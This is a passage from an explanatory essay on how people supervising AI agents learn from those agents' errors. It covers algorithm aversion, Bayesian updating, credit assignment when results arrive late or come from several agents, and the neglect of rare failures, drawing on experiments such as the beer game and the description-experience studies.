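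There were hints that easy errors matter to some people. Among participants who had seen five errors on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than the rest. Easy errors also lowered participants' general expectations of what AI could do for them slightly more than hard ones did. The bidding result does not contradict the experiments on blatant mistakes, because participants got a summary of the tool's errors and could recognize a wrong diagram whether it was simple or complex. Perhaps people's reactions depend on how sure they are that they have seen a mistake, however hard the task was.

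The reaction was surprisingly small. Participants who saw five errors had watched the tool succeed 50% of the time, while those who saw one error had watched it succeed 90% of the time. If they had taken these rates at face value, their bids would have been 20 cents apart. Someone who began with no idea of the success rate and updated by Bayes' rule would have bid about 17 cents less after five errors than after one. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had some reason to discount the demonstration, since they would now be writing the instructions themselves and may already have had firm opinions about such tools. But the bids show no sign of overcorrection and look more like the conservatism that psychologists found in people's judgements about urns. The experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been slower or quicker to lose confidence in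 a human illustrator.

People may also judge a mistake by whether they expect it to happen again. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. This assumption may be partly right for an AI agent. If the underlying model stays the same and nothing records the correction, the agent may well repeat a mistake that a new employee would make only once.

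### A low opinion or a dislike

A supervisor may drop an AI because they think it does worse work or because they dislike relying on it. Only the first reason should respond to evidence. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two with a model of someone who judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. In slightly simplified notation,

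*aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of using the algorithm − dislike of using the human)*.

The weight *w* is the precision of the judge's prior belief divided by the combined precision of that belief and of what they can see of the work. If the work is hard to assess, *w* is close to 1 and the judge relies on their general opinion of algorithms. If they can see exactly how good the work is, *w* falls to 0 and that opinion no longer affects their judgment, though their dislike of algorithms still does.

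Suppose a supervisor believes that people's reports score 7 out of 10 for quality on average and an AI's score 6, and dislikes using the AI as much as losing 0.3 points of quality. If a report is as informative as the supervisor's prior belief, the weight on that belief, *w*, is one half, and aversion is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the report is nine times as informative, *w* is one tenth and aversion falls to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If aversion shrinks as the work becomes easier to judge, at least part of it must come from beliefs. Any aversion that remains when quality is plain to see comes from dislike.

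Antoniou tested the model with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgement. Everyone saw the same answers, but some were told that economists had written them, others that AI chatbots had, and a control group was told nothing about the source. Some questions had clear mathematical answers and others called for judgement, where prior opinions should matter more. Antoniou found no significant aversion to AI on either type of question.

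The result doesn't rule out a modest bias. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou set out to exclude a rather large difference of 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5. Beliefs and dislike could also have cancelled each other out, although nothing in the data suggests they did. More importantly, participants got no feedback until the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after people watch an AI fail.

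The formula still helps in interpreting the 2015 experiments. Seeing an algorithm fail is a good reason to lower one's estimate of its ability, but not to dislike using it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that falling confidence explained part of the move away from the model. Some of the effect remained when comparing people who reported similar confidence, and the researchers suggest that the confidence scale may have missed people's "disdain" for a model they had seen err. In most of the experiments, though, the alternative to the model was the participant's own forecast, so some of the apparent dislike of the algorithm may be fondness for one's own judgement.

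### When the evidence stops coming

A supervisor who doesn't dislike an AI and judges the evidence correctly can still end up with too low an opinion of it. The supervisor in the earlier example starts from Beta(1,19), an expected failure rate of 5%. Suppose they stop using an agent once their estimate of its failure rate passes 9%. They will stop if it fails once in the first two tasks or twice in the first 13. If the agent actually fails on 5% of tasks, about 19% of such supervisors will stop using it within 13 tasks.

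Each of them has applied Bayes' rule correctly and now holds an estimate nearly twice as high as the truth. They will never correct it, because they have stopped using the agent. A supervisor whose agent has a lucky start keeps using it and can learn that their opinion was too high. So supervisors' average opinion of the agent will be too low. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

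Often a supervisor overrides an AI but continues to receive its recommendations. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, models this case mathematically. In the model, a doctor decides which patients need a biopsy, with advice from a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor. Only a biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, so if the doctor doesn't order one, their opinion of the machine stays the same.

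Suppose a good machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy ones, while a poor machine flags 70% and 30%. When a biopsy confirms a cancer that the machine flagged, the odds that the machine is good should rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but when the biopsy finds no cancer, the odds should fall by a factor of three.

Now suppose the machine is good, the doctor follows it completely, and 5% of patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine correctly flags 45 of the 50 with cancer and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 without it. The doctor sees more false alarms than successes and loses faith in the machine, although this is how a good machine performs. The doctor gives it no credit for the 855 healthy patients it correctly didn't flag. With these numbers, a doctor who follows a good machine will tend to lose confidence in it whenever fewer than about a third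 of patients have cancer.

Once the doctor's confidence is low enough, they go back to ordering biopsies on their own judgement. Some of these biopsies are ones the machine advised against, so the doctor starts to see that a good machine's negatives are correct. The doctor's confidence recovers, they follow the machine again, and the false alarms accumulate again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough, the doctor will repeat this cycle forever. When it is common, the doctor may instead settle on the belief that the machine is better than they are when it is actually worse. In this model, a mistaken low opinion of the machine keeps returning but never becomes permanent, because the doctor still sees the machine's advice when not following it.

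The doctor could escape the cycle by counting the machine's recommendations as well as the biopsy results. In the example, a good machine flags 14% of all patients and a poor one flags 32%, so the doctor could see the difference without any biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan assume that the doctor ignores this information, and they call the resulting error a verification bias.

Full feedback doesn't entirely stop people from turning away from an algorithm after it fails. Gill and colleagues had people play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm that predicted their opponent's next move. Players made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then stayed or switched. After each round, they could see how both options would have turned out. Early errors still reduced their reliance on the algorithm, and early successes increased it. After accepting advice,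 players responded to the outcome, but rejecting advice consistently made them more likely to reject it again. Missing information can't explain this, because players could see what the rejected advice would have earned.

### When a sharp reaction is reasonable

A supervisor who rightly trusts an AI much less after a failure may still be wrong to stop using it. If the new agent fails its first task, its estimated failure rate is 9.5%. But if the employee who would otherwise do the work gets 12% of such tasks wrong, and the errors are equally harmful, the agent is still the better choice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants went wrong in choosing between the algorithm and the human alternative.

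The case for reacting sharply to a failure is stronger if failures cluster, and the agent sessions that Yan and colleagues analysed suggest that they do, to a modest degree. Their model gives the agent a baseline risk of error, which rises after each error and then gradually falls back. It also allows an error of one kind, such as a false belief about the project, to raise the risk of another kind, such as an invalid command. They fitted the model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors.

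This model predicted the timing of errors better than one that had the same context but ignored earlier errors. The gain was 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), roughly equivalent to giving each of the 52 errors a 21% higher probability. On the second archive, which records agents working under competing goals, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions. A recent error is therefore a useful warning, but these average gains are far too small to justify abandoning an agent after one mistake. They may understate the danger immediately after an error and overstate it later.

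Yan and colleagues also cite experiments in which inserting mistakes into a language model's context made its later steps less accurate. The tested models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may be weaker in some current agents. Where it does occur, a failure should lower a supervisor's trust in the rest of that session more than in a new session that doesn't inherit the faulty context.

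How long the extra checking should last depends on how fast the risk fades. Suppose an agent is known to fail on 1% of tasks, but a failure adds 6 percentage points to the risk on the next task, and this extra risk halves with every task after that. If the agent doesn't fail again, its chances of failure on the next six tasks are 7%, 4%, 2.5%, 1.75%, 1.4% and 1.2%. Checking is worthwhile above the earlier threshold of about 1.3%, so the supervisor should check five tasks and then stop. If the failure had instead cast doubt on the agent's long-run failure rate, as it did for the supervisor who faced 74 more checks, the supervisor here would need to keep checking for much longer.

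## Correcting the wrong thing when results come late and several AIs are involved

The supervisor who checked five more tasks after a failure knew which agent had failed, and on which task. Supervisors often know neither, because the result arrives weeks after the decisions behind it or because several agents contributed to it. Credit assignment is researchers' term for working out which earlier action, or which agent, caused a later result. A supervisor who gets this wrong can correct the wrong action or agent, even if the size of the correction is right.

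### Several explanations for one result

Suppose a shop uses two AI agents to run a month-long sale. A pricing agent sets the prices at the start and cuts them halfway through, and a stock agent places an order at each of those times. The owner expected a profit of $20,000 but makes $8,000. Here are four ways to account for the $12,000 shortfall, with each decision's effect in thousands of dollars.

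| Explanation | Opening prices | First order | Price cut | Second order | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening prices were too high | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stock agent ordered too much both times | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Both agents went wrong halfway through | 0 | 0 | −5 | −7 | 0 |
| Customers were buying less everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 |

Every row adds up to −12, so the final profit doesn't show which explanation is right. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely under every explanation leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the owner already thought the stock agent was three times as likely to go wrong as the pricing agent, they should think the same after the sale. Suspecting the stock agent more because of the result would be a mistake.

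The contributions may not even add up. Perhaps the price cut brought in a rush of customers, the second order was small, and the shop sold out. Keeping the old prices would have saved the whole $12,000, and so would a bigger order. The two agents' contributions then come to $24,000 for a loss of $12,000. (Whether either agent, or the owner, was at fault is a separate question.)

To tell which explanation is right, the owner needs another sale in which only one thing changes. If they replace the stock agent, tell the pricing agent to be more careful, and see profits recover, they won't know which change helped. Even a full log of what each agent did may not be enough to identify the cause. According to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failures in teams of language-model agents, finding the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong often requires subtle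 judgment and takes people a lot of work.

### How machines learn from late results

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem since Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. It is central to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) gives the example of chess, where a player finds out only at the end whether they have won and must then work out what each move contributed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats working out which earlier actions led to a result as a different problem from dividing credit among several agents. The shop's owner has both problems, because the results come late and several AIs are involved.

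A common way to measure an action's influence is to compare two averages:

*credit = (average total reward after taking this action in this situation) − (average total reward from this situation)*.

If sales like this one earn $20,000 on average, but only $17,000 when the agent cuts prices halfway through, the price cut gets a credit of −$3,000, even in a month when the sale happens to go well. A program can estimate such averages by playing a game thousands of times, but the owner may have seen only four sales.

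Programs also need a way to connect a reward to actions taken some time before. One method is the eligibility trace, a fading memory of recent actions. When a reward arrives, the latest action gets the most credit and earlier ones get progressively less. If the memory fades too fast, the program never credits the action that mattered. Rare rewards are still a fundamental challenge for these programs, according to *SpikeCredit* (2026).

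### How people learn from them

People have trouble with even a short delay in feedback if they don't know to look for one. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, had 40 students and researchers choose between pairs of shapes for up to 501 trials. In one pair, shape A earned a point immediately and B earned nothing. In another, C earned a point and D earned nothing, but the point appeared one to five trials later, when the participant was choosing between E and F. The choice between E and F did not affect the score.

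Nearly everyone learned to choose A, but they chose C only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Nine people met the researchers' criterion for having learned to choose C. Eight met the same criterion for D, which never earned anything, so some of the nine may have been lucky. Only one person described the task correctly afterwards.

Twenty-six participants developed a clear preference for E or F, the shapes on screen when the delayed point arrived. Only four of them had earned significantly more points after choosing their preferred shape, and sticking to one shape carried no penalty. So although Hirata and colleagues suggest that the preference may be superstition, many participants may have just settled into a habit.

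The researchers then explained the structure to ten new participants without saying which shape was which. All ten learned to choose C, typically after about 100 trials. So the first group struggled mostly because they didn't know what kind of connection to look for. Supervisors usually know more than that group did, since they know what each agent does and roughly when its work should show up in the results.

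Delays do more harm when a worse option brings a reward sooner. Nguyen and colleagues had 400 people search a grid for the most valuable of four targets, over 40 rounds on the same grid. People reached the best target in 71% of rounds when it was one step further away than the nearest alternative, but in only 48% when it was four steps further. With the map hidden, these figures fell to 63% and 24%.

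Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the learning model that best matched people, out of four, was the one that gives every step of a round equal credit for the final result. But the match was loose. In the easier grids, this model took a shortest path to the best target in only 14% of rounds, compared with 66% for people, so people were evidently doing something cleverer than spreading credit evenly.

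Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and other participants towards strategies that produced quick results, even when these strategies were worse. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they first believed in. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the other participants when those beliefs were wrong. Late results can therefore lead to too little correction as well as too much.

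### Blaming the customers

The best-known experiment on late results is the beer game, which involves no AI. Sterman (1987) analysed it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own orders, which take several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case they owe a customer costs $1. Customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and stays there.

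The factories' orders nevertheless peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and the 11 teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Players ordered more when stock ran low but, on average, took account of only 34% of what was already on its way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes. A supervisor makes much the same mistake if they rewrite an agent's instructions on Monday, see no improvement on Tuesday and rewrite them again before Monday's change could have affected the results.

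After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew large swings that had never happened, and many thought better forecasts would have helped them. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop someone who ignores outstanding orders from ordering too much. The players had some excuse for blaming demand, since only the retailers saw the customers' orders, and the factory managers were receiving orders that did swing widely.

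Uncertainty about demand can't fully explain the swings in orders, however. As *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts, Croson and Donohue later told every player how customer demand was distributed and removed the usual business reasons for erratic ordering. Orders still swung, partly because players didn't fully account for goods they had ordered but not yet received. Language-model agents that place orders make this mistake too, so their supervisor may have to catch an error that he or she would likely make as well.

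Fu and Gonzalez found that players of the game improved significantly with repeated practice, contrary to earlier doubts that people can learn in such environments. Supervisors may not get that practice if the agents, or the models they run on, keep changing.

### Several AIs judged as one

A supervisor of several AIs may not try to work out which one failed. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people steered a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but participants seemed to form a single opinion of the whole system. This fits system-wide trust theory, which predicts that one unreliable aid also lowers trust in the aids near it (*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*).

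In the earlier cost example, checking was worthwhile when an agent failed on more than about 1.3% of tasks. If one agent fails on 2% of tasks and another on 0.4%, and both do the same amount of work, their average failure rate is 1.2%. A supervisor going by that average would check neither agent, although checking the first would save money.

Pooling can be sensible when two agents run on the same model. Pooling also comes more naturally with two side-by-side gauges than with agents that do obviously different jobs, so the effect may be weaker when a supervisor's agents have little in common.

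### Two advisers in a naval battle

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied delayed results and multiple AIs together. Participants commanded one side in a naval battle game and had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, a DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, an OffenseAI recommended how many to send to attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Each aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so it was unwise to launch them all at once. The final score compared the damage to the two carriers, and the closing screen showed any negative score as zero.

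Thirty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 26, who each played six games after two practice games. Half saw each AI's confidence in its recommendations. Parakh and Feigh placed each game on a five-step scale from risk-seeking (mostly attack) through three kinds of balanced play to loss-averse (mostly defence). The balanced games differed in how early players sent aircraft to defend and how many they sent at a time. A sixth label, "erratic", covered games in which players sent defenders when there was no enemy to fight. For balanced games, the researchers also noted whether the attack came early or late.

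Players scored highest with balanced play and a late, gradual defence. The DefenseAI recommended sending several defenders immediately, so players did best if they sometimes overrode it. The OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack mattered less to the score.

Parakh and Feigh report that how often players switched strategy depended on both the result of the last game and the strategy they had used in it (*p* = .008). After bad games, many players abandoned risk-seeking play or the immediate defence that the AI favoured, while loss-averse players mostly kept their strategy. Players made fewer large changes after good games.

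Players also became more cautious after a score of −4 or worse than after a score of 4 or better (*p* = .043). The published effect size implies that a randomly chosen change after a big loss is more cautious than one after a big gain about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers included all scores of at least 1 or at most −1, this figure was about 58% and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = .135). Perhaps only severe losses make people more cautious, but the researchers did not test whether the 65% and the 58% differ.

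Players who kept the same balanced defence after a bad game often delayed their next attack, whereas after a good game they tended to keep their timing (*p* = .002). The pattern was similar when the analysis also included players who had moved from one balanced defence to another (*p* = .005). The researchers infer that players couldn't tell which decisions had lost them the game, and so adjusted the attack when they should have changed the defence.

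### What the tests of switching measured

The statistics give less support to this account than they seem to. Parakh and Feigh tested switching with Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts, and their published coefficients and standard errors are enough to recover the counts they used. These include games after which the player changed nothing. For the wider analysis of attack timing, they are:

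| Result of the game | Player had attacked early | Player had attacked late |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 6 |
| Good | 8 | 17 |

A likelihood-ratio test of whether the two rows differ gives a statistic of 8.01, which matches the published value. The test therefore shows that games with an early attack ended badly more often than games with a late attack, but not how many players changed their timing afterwards.

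The result for overall strategy (*p* = .008) has the same flaw, and the recovered counts again reproduce the published statistic. Risk-seeking play stands out after bad games because 20 of the bad games were risk-seeking and only 4 were loss-averse. The researchers' charts of the transitions suggest that players switched more after bad games, and they may well have, but these tests don't establish it.

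The test of caution after extreme results did measure changes between games. But like the other tests, it treats every pair of games as independent, even though all the pairs came from 26 people, who could each contribute up to five. A few players with strong habits could therefore have a large effect on the result.

### Did players overcorrect?

Parakh and Feigh didn't estimate how much change the evidence warranted, so their results can't show that players overcorrected. Some of the caution was probably an improvement. The best strategy lay one step from the risk-seeking end of the scale, so a player who had been attacking recklessly was right to become a little more careful.

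The scale itself could also produce part of the pattern, because risk-seeking players can only become more cautious and loss-averse players can only become less cautious. Leaving out erratic play, 20 of the 56 bad games in the analysis were risk-seeking, compared with 8 of the 59 good ones. Even if players had picked their next strategy at random, they would have tended to become more cautious after bad games.

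The games also varied in difficulty, following one of two fixed orders. A hard game never followed another hard game, and in one of the orders every easy game came just before a hard one. Players who had just done badly therefore often faced a different number of enemies in the next game, which could change how they used their aircraft even if they kept the same general plan.

Players had well-trained AI advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were highest. Anyone who judged the advisers by the score would tend to trust the worse ones more. Because adviser quality changed with difficulty, we also can't tell whether players were reacting to the result or to the advice.

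### Did they correct the wrong thing?

The counts in the table cast doubt on the claim that players fixed the wrong part of their game. Two thirds of the games with an early attack ended badly, compared with about a quarter of those with a late attack. A player who responded to a loss by attacking later may have been right to do so. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this gap, and the table includes only games in which the player was balanced and remained so in the next game. But even if the timing of the defence mattered more, improving the timing of the attack could still be worthwhile.

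The two decisions also drew on the same five aircraft, so delaying the attack left more of them for a late, gradual defence, which was the best kind. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have associated their losses with too little defence and held aircraft back for that reason. If so, these players had identified the right problem but addressed it indirectly.

After each game, players answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted each AI, whether either had made a completely wrong suggestion, and what they would do differently next time. The article doesn't analyse their answers, so it can't establish whether players blamed either AI, or which one.

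Parakh and Feigh also acknowledge that they identified the best strategy from game scores and did not prove it optimal. The evidence for it appears thin, since the recovered counts show that only 3 of the 122 games in the analysis of switching used it, though all 3 ended well. The researchers judged players' errors against the recommendations the AIs had made when playing without a human. Once a player departed from that sequence, the battle and the advice changed, so many players never faced the choices used to judge them.

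The experiment also can't show that AI made credit assignment harder. Parakh and Feigh write that human–AI systems with late results and several agents can amplify biases, but they had no comparison groups that played without AI, with human advisers, with a single adviser, or with feedback after each decision. The beer game is better evidence that late results lead people to correct the wrong thing, because Sterman set customer demand himself and knew it changed only once.

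## Learning an AI's reliability from short records and rare failures

A supervisor who knows which agent produced each result can still misjudge an agent, because they usually have only a few results to go on. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of tasks and another on 20%. Over ten tasks each, the worse agent has a 38% chance of failing no more often than the better one. Ten tasks are therefore often too few to show which agent to keep, even though they may feel like a fair trial.

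Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1971 that people expect even a small sample to look very much like the population it came from. Psychologists call this belief the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers in statistics. One consequence is the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a streak is due to end. Someone who thinks short sequences should look balanced will expect a tail after five heads in a row. The hot-hand belief, whose name comes from basketball, is the opposite expectation, that a streak of success will continue. The same person can hold both beliefs, because people tend to expect reversals from chance devices and continuation from skilled performers.

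Either belief is a mistake only if the odds stay the same from one try to the next. If an agent's failures cluster, some belief in streaks is correct, and Yan and colleagues found modest clustering.

### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

An AI is a machine, but people often credit it with skill. To see which kind of streak they expect from it, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people online the same 24 rows of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. For a third of the participants, the rows recorded an AI model's stock price predictions; for another third, a person's predictions; and for the rest, dice rolls that succeeded if they beat a fixed but undisclosed number. After each row, participants said whether they would count on the ninth outcome being a success. One of these answers, picked at random, earned £0.75 if it was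 right. The analysis excluded the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, leaving 810.

Each row had a counterpart with the successes and failures swapped, so a person's reliance on past success can be measured as how often they counted on the ninth outcome after mostly successes minus how often they did so after mostly failures. The score is 1 for someone who always follows the majority and 0 for someone who ignores the record. The average score was 0.608 for the human forecasters' records, 0.560 for the AI's and 0.296 for the dice.

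The difference between the AI and the humans is uncertain. When Herold and colleagues compared one score per participant, it was small enough to be due to chance. In a regression on all 19,440 answers, it was highly significant, but that regression let participants differ only in general optimism, not in how strongly they reacted to past success. One person's 24 answers reflect the same habits, so treating them as nearly independent can make a difference look more certain than it is. It is much clearer that people read the AI's record in nearly the same way as a person's and quite differently from the dice's.

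To test reactions to streaks, the researchers compared rows with the same outcomes in reverse order, so that the successes came either early or late. With dice, people were 13.6 percentage points less likely to count on another success when the successes came late, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. For the AI and the human forecasters, the average effect was close to zero, with no detectable difference between them. The regression found that people slightly expected a reversal from the AI too, and there was no sign that they thought it had a hot hand.

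The dice were the source whose past results deserved close attention. The researchers drew the number to beat at random from one to six, so a row with six successes in eight rolls probably had a number that was easy to beat. By Bayes' rule, the ninth roll has a 70% chance of success after six successes, compared with 30% after only two. The best strategy was always to bet on the more frequent past result, which would have scored 1, but participants seem to have thought that the dice's past results weren't worth studying.

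It is harder to say how much people should have relied on the forecasters' records. Predicting tomorrow's price from the last five days with better than chance accuracy is hard, so six correct predictions out of eight may be mostly luck. But even if the record means little, betting on a seventh correct prediction is no worse than betting against it, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether someone puts the chance at 51% or 95%. Herold and colleagues deliberately didn't assess whether people's inferences were correct, so their results can't establish that people read too much into an AI's short record.

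At the end, participants learned how many of their 24 answers had been right. The researchers had chosen among real ninth outcomes so that typical answers would be mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the others. Everyone then chose an AI or a person for one more round. Among those who had judged the AI, 65% chose it again after good feedback and 47% after bad. Among those who had judged people, 25% chose a person again after good feedback and 12% after bad. The two drops, 18 and 13 points, were not significantly different. However, the feedback was about participants' own answers, so these results are weaker evidence about what happens when an AI itself has a bad run.

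### How far beliefs move

People asked to estimate an AI's accuracy as a number often revise their estimates too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, participants completed ten rounds per task, in which they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and found out whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

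The more evidence a belief already rests on, the less one new observation should change it, as the earlier Beta distribution examples showed. If someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time, and that belief has as much weight as ten observed tasks, one more correct answer should raise it to 72.7%. If the belief has the weight of twenty tasks, the same answer should raise it to only 71.4%, about half as far. So people with twice as much relevant experience as the benchmark assumes will seem to update about half as much as they should, even if they follow Bayes' rule exactly. This may apply to some participants, who had probably used chatbots for years.

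Slow updating can occur alongside the law of small numbers. In the urn problems described earlier, people neglected sample size and still updated too little. A supervisor may likewise find five successes out of five more persuasive than 46 out of 50, and underreact to both.

Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A final belief 10 points higher in one task led to a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. The researchers expected rational users to reset their beliefs for each new task, which seems too strict. If models that are good at grammar also tend to be better at planning travel, some carry-over is justified, and the right amount depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. Carry-over is most dangerous when the tasks differ in ways the supervisor can't see. A month of sorting invoices without error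 is only weak evidence that an agent can negotiate with a supplier.

Telling people how accurate an AI is may not change much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants who received information about the AI's accuracy later estimated it at 68.2%, compared with 67.0% among those who received none. The information improved some of their more specific beliefs but made no meaningful difference to how far they moved towards the AI's recommendations overall.

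### Reading about a rare failure and living with the risk

A short record is particularly misleading about rare failures, because it often contains none. In a 2003 study by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, people chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $3, and the other paid $4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Nobody told the players the odds, so they had to learn them by playing. They chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in words in 1979, only 20% of people took the risk. Rare events weigh more in people's choices when they read about them than when they learn of them by experience, a difference researchers call the description-experience gap.

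Barron and Erev's players made hundreds of choices, while Kahneman and Tversky's participants made one, so the gap could have come from repetition. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues ruled this out in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a study of 100 students in Haifa. Half read the odds. The others could press each button as often as they liked without consequences, then made a single choice for real money. The two groups' choices still differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

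One of the six problems resembles the decision whether to check an agent's work. Students could lose 3 points for certain, like the effort spent on a check, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Most of the gap came from students who had seen too few losses. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students met the loss less often than its true odds implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who met it at least as often as the odds implied, only 6 (46%) gambled, which is not far from the 36% among students who had read the odds. Recent presses also mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in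 the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Chance alone may not explain why students saw the rare events so seldom. In two of the other problems, where the rare event had a 20% chance, 49 of the 50 students saw it less than 20% of the time. With samples of this size, chance should produce that for only about 30 of them. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how often a small sample misleads people.

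The pattern also appears in people who keep looking. Barron and Erev's players had 400 rounds of a similar choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, and they still gambled 60% of the time. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that feedback leads most people to behave as if they believed "it won't happen to me."

### What a handful of memories leaves out

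A simple formula shows how this can happen even to someone who has seen plenty of failures. If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, each task has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. If failures are independent, the probability that *k* remembered tasks contain no failure at all is

*P*(no failure among *k* tasks) = (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Tasks remembered | Agent fails on 10% of tasks | Agent fails on 2% | Agent fails on 0.2% |
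|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 15 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 90% |
| 150 | almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

In the earlier cost example, a check cost $40 and was worth $60 at a failure rate of 2%, so the supervisor should check. Suppose they decide by recalling five random past tasks. In 90% of cases they will recall no failures and wrongly skip the check. In the other 10% they will recall at least one failure, estimate the failure rate at 20% or more, and value the check at $600 or more. Over many such decisions their estimates average 2%, the true rate, even though most of the decisions are wrong. A supervisor who recalls 50 tasks will still skip the check 36% of the time.

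People may also neglect rare events because they react mainly to the latest result. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, compared the two explanations. The first model keeps a running average for each option:

*new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff*.

If *α* is close to 1, only the latest payoff matters. In the rival sampling model, a person remembers many past rounds but decides by averaging the payoffs from a few of them, drawn at random. In the study, 246 people played a game with rare accidents under two or three sets of payoffs. The researchers fitted each model to a person's choices under some payoffs and used it to predict that person's choices under the others. The sampling model predicted better for 64% of people. If it is right, a supervisor may recall an old failure on one occasion and not on the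 next, rather than the memory simply fading with time.

The game also shows a possible consequence of neglecting rare events. Players could choose a safe option, a moderately risky one with a 3% chance of an accident, or a very risky one with a 6% chance. An accident cost 20 points. The experimenters then increased a "tax" on the moderately risky option, hoping to move players to the safe one. In one group, raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 points increased the accident rate from 2.6% to 3.8%, because many players moved to the very risky option instead. A player who recalls five rounds of the very risky option will remember no accidents 73% of the time, and without accidents that option looks the best of the three. Something similar could happen in an office if the approved way of using an agent becomes so tedious that staff switch to a riskier one.

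Relying on a few cases is sometimes reasonable. If an agent was switched to a new model last week, its ten latest tasks may be a better guide to its reliability than the 500 before them.

### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

People can neglect a rare failure when making choices even while overestimating how likely it is, as Barron and Yechiam (2009) found in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. In their first experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. After every round they saw the results of both options, so even those who avoided the gamble saw when it would have lost. During the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the gamble would lose in the next round.

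People estimated the chance of the rare loss at 27% on average, well above the roughly 16% they had seen. By that estimate, the gamble would lose almost twice as much on average as the certain loss, yet they took it in 80% of those rounds. When the rare event was a large gain, people also overestimated its chances but still mostly turned the gamble down.

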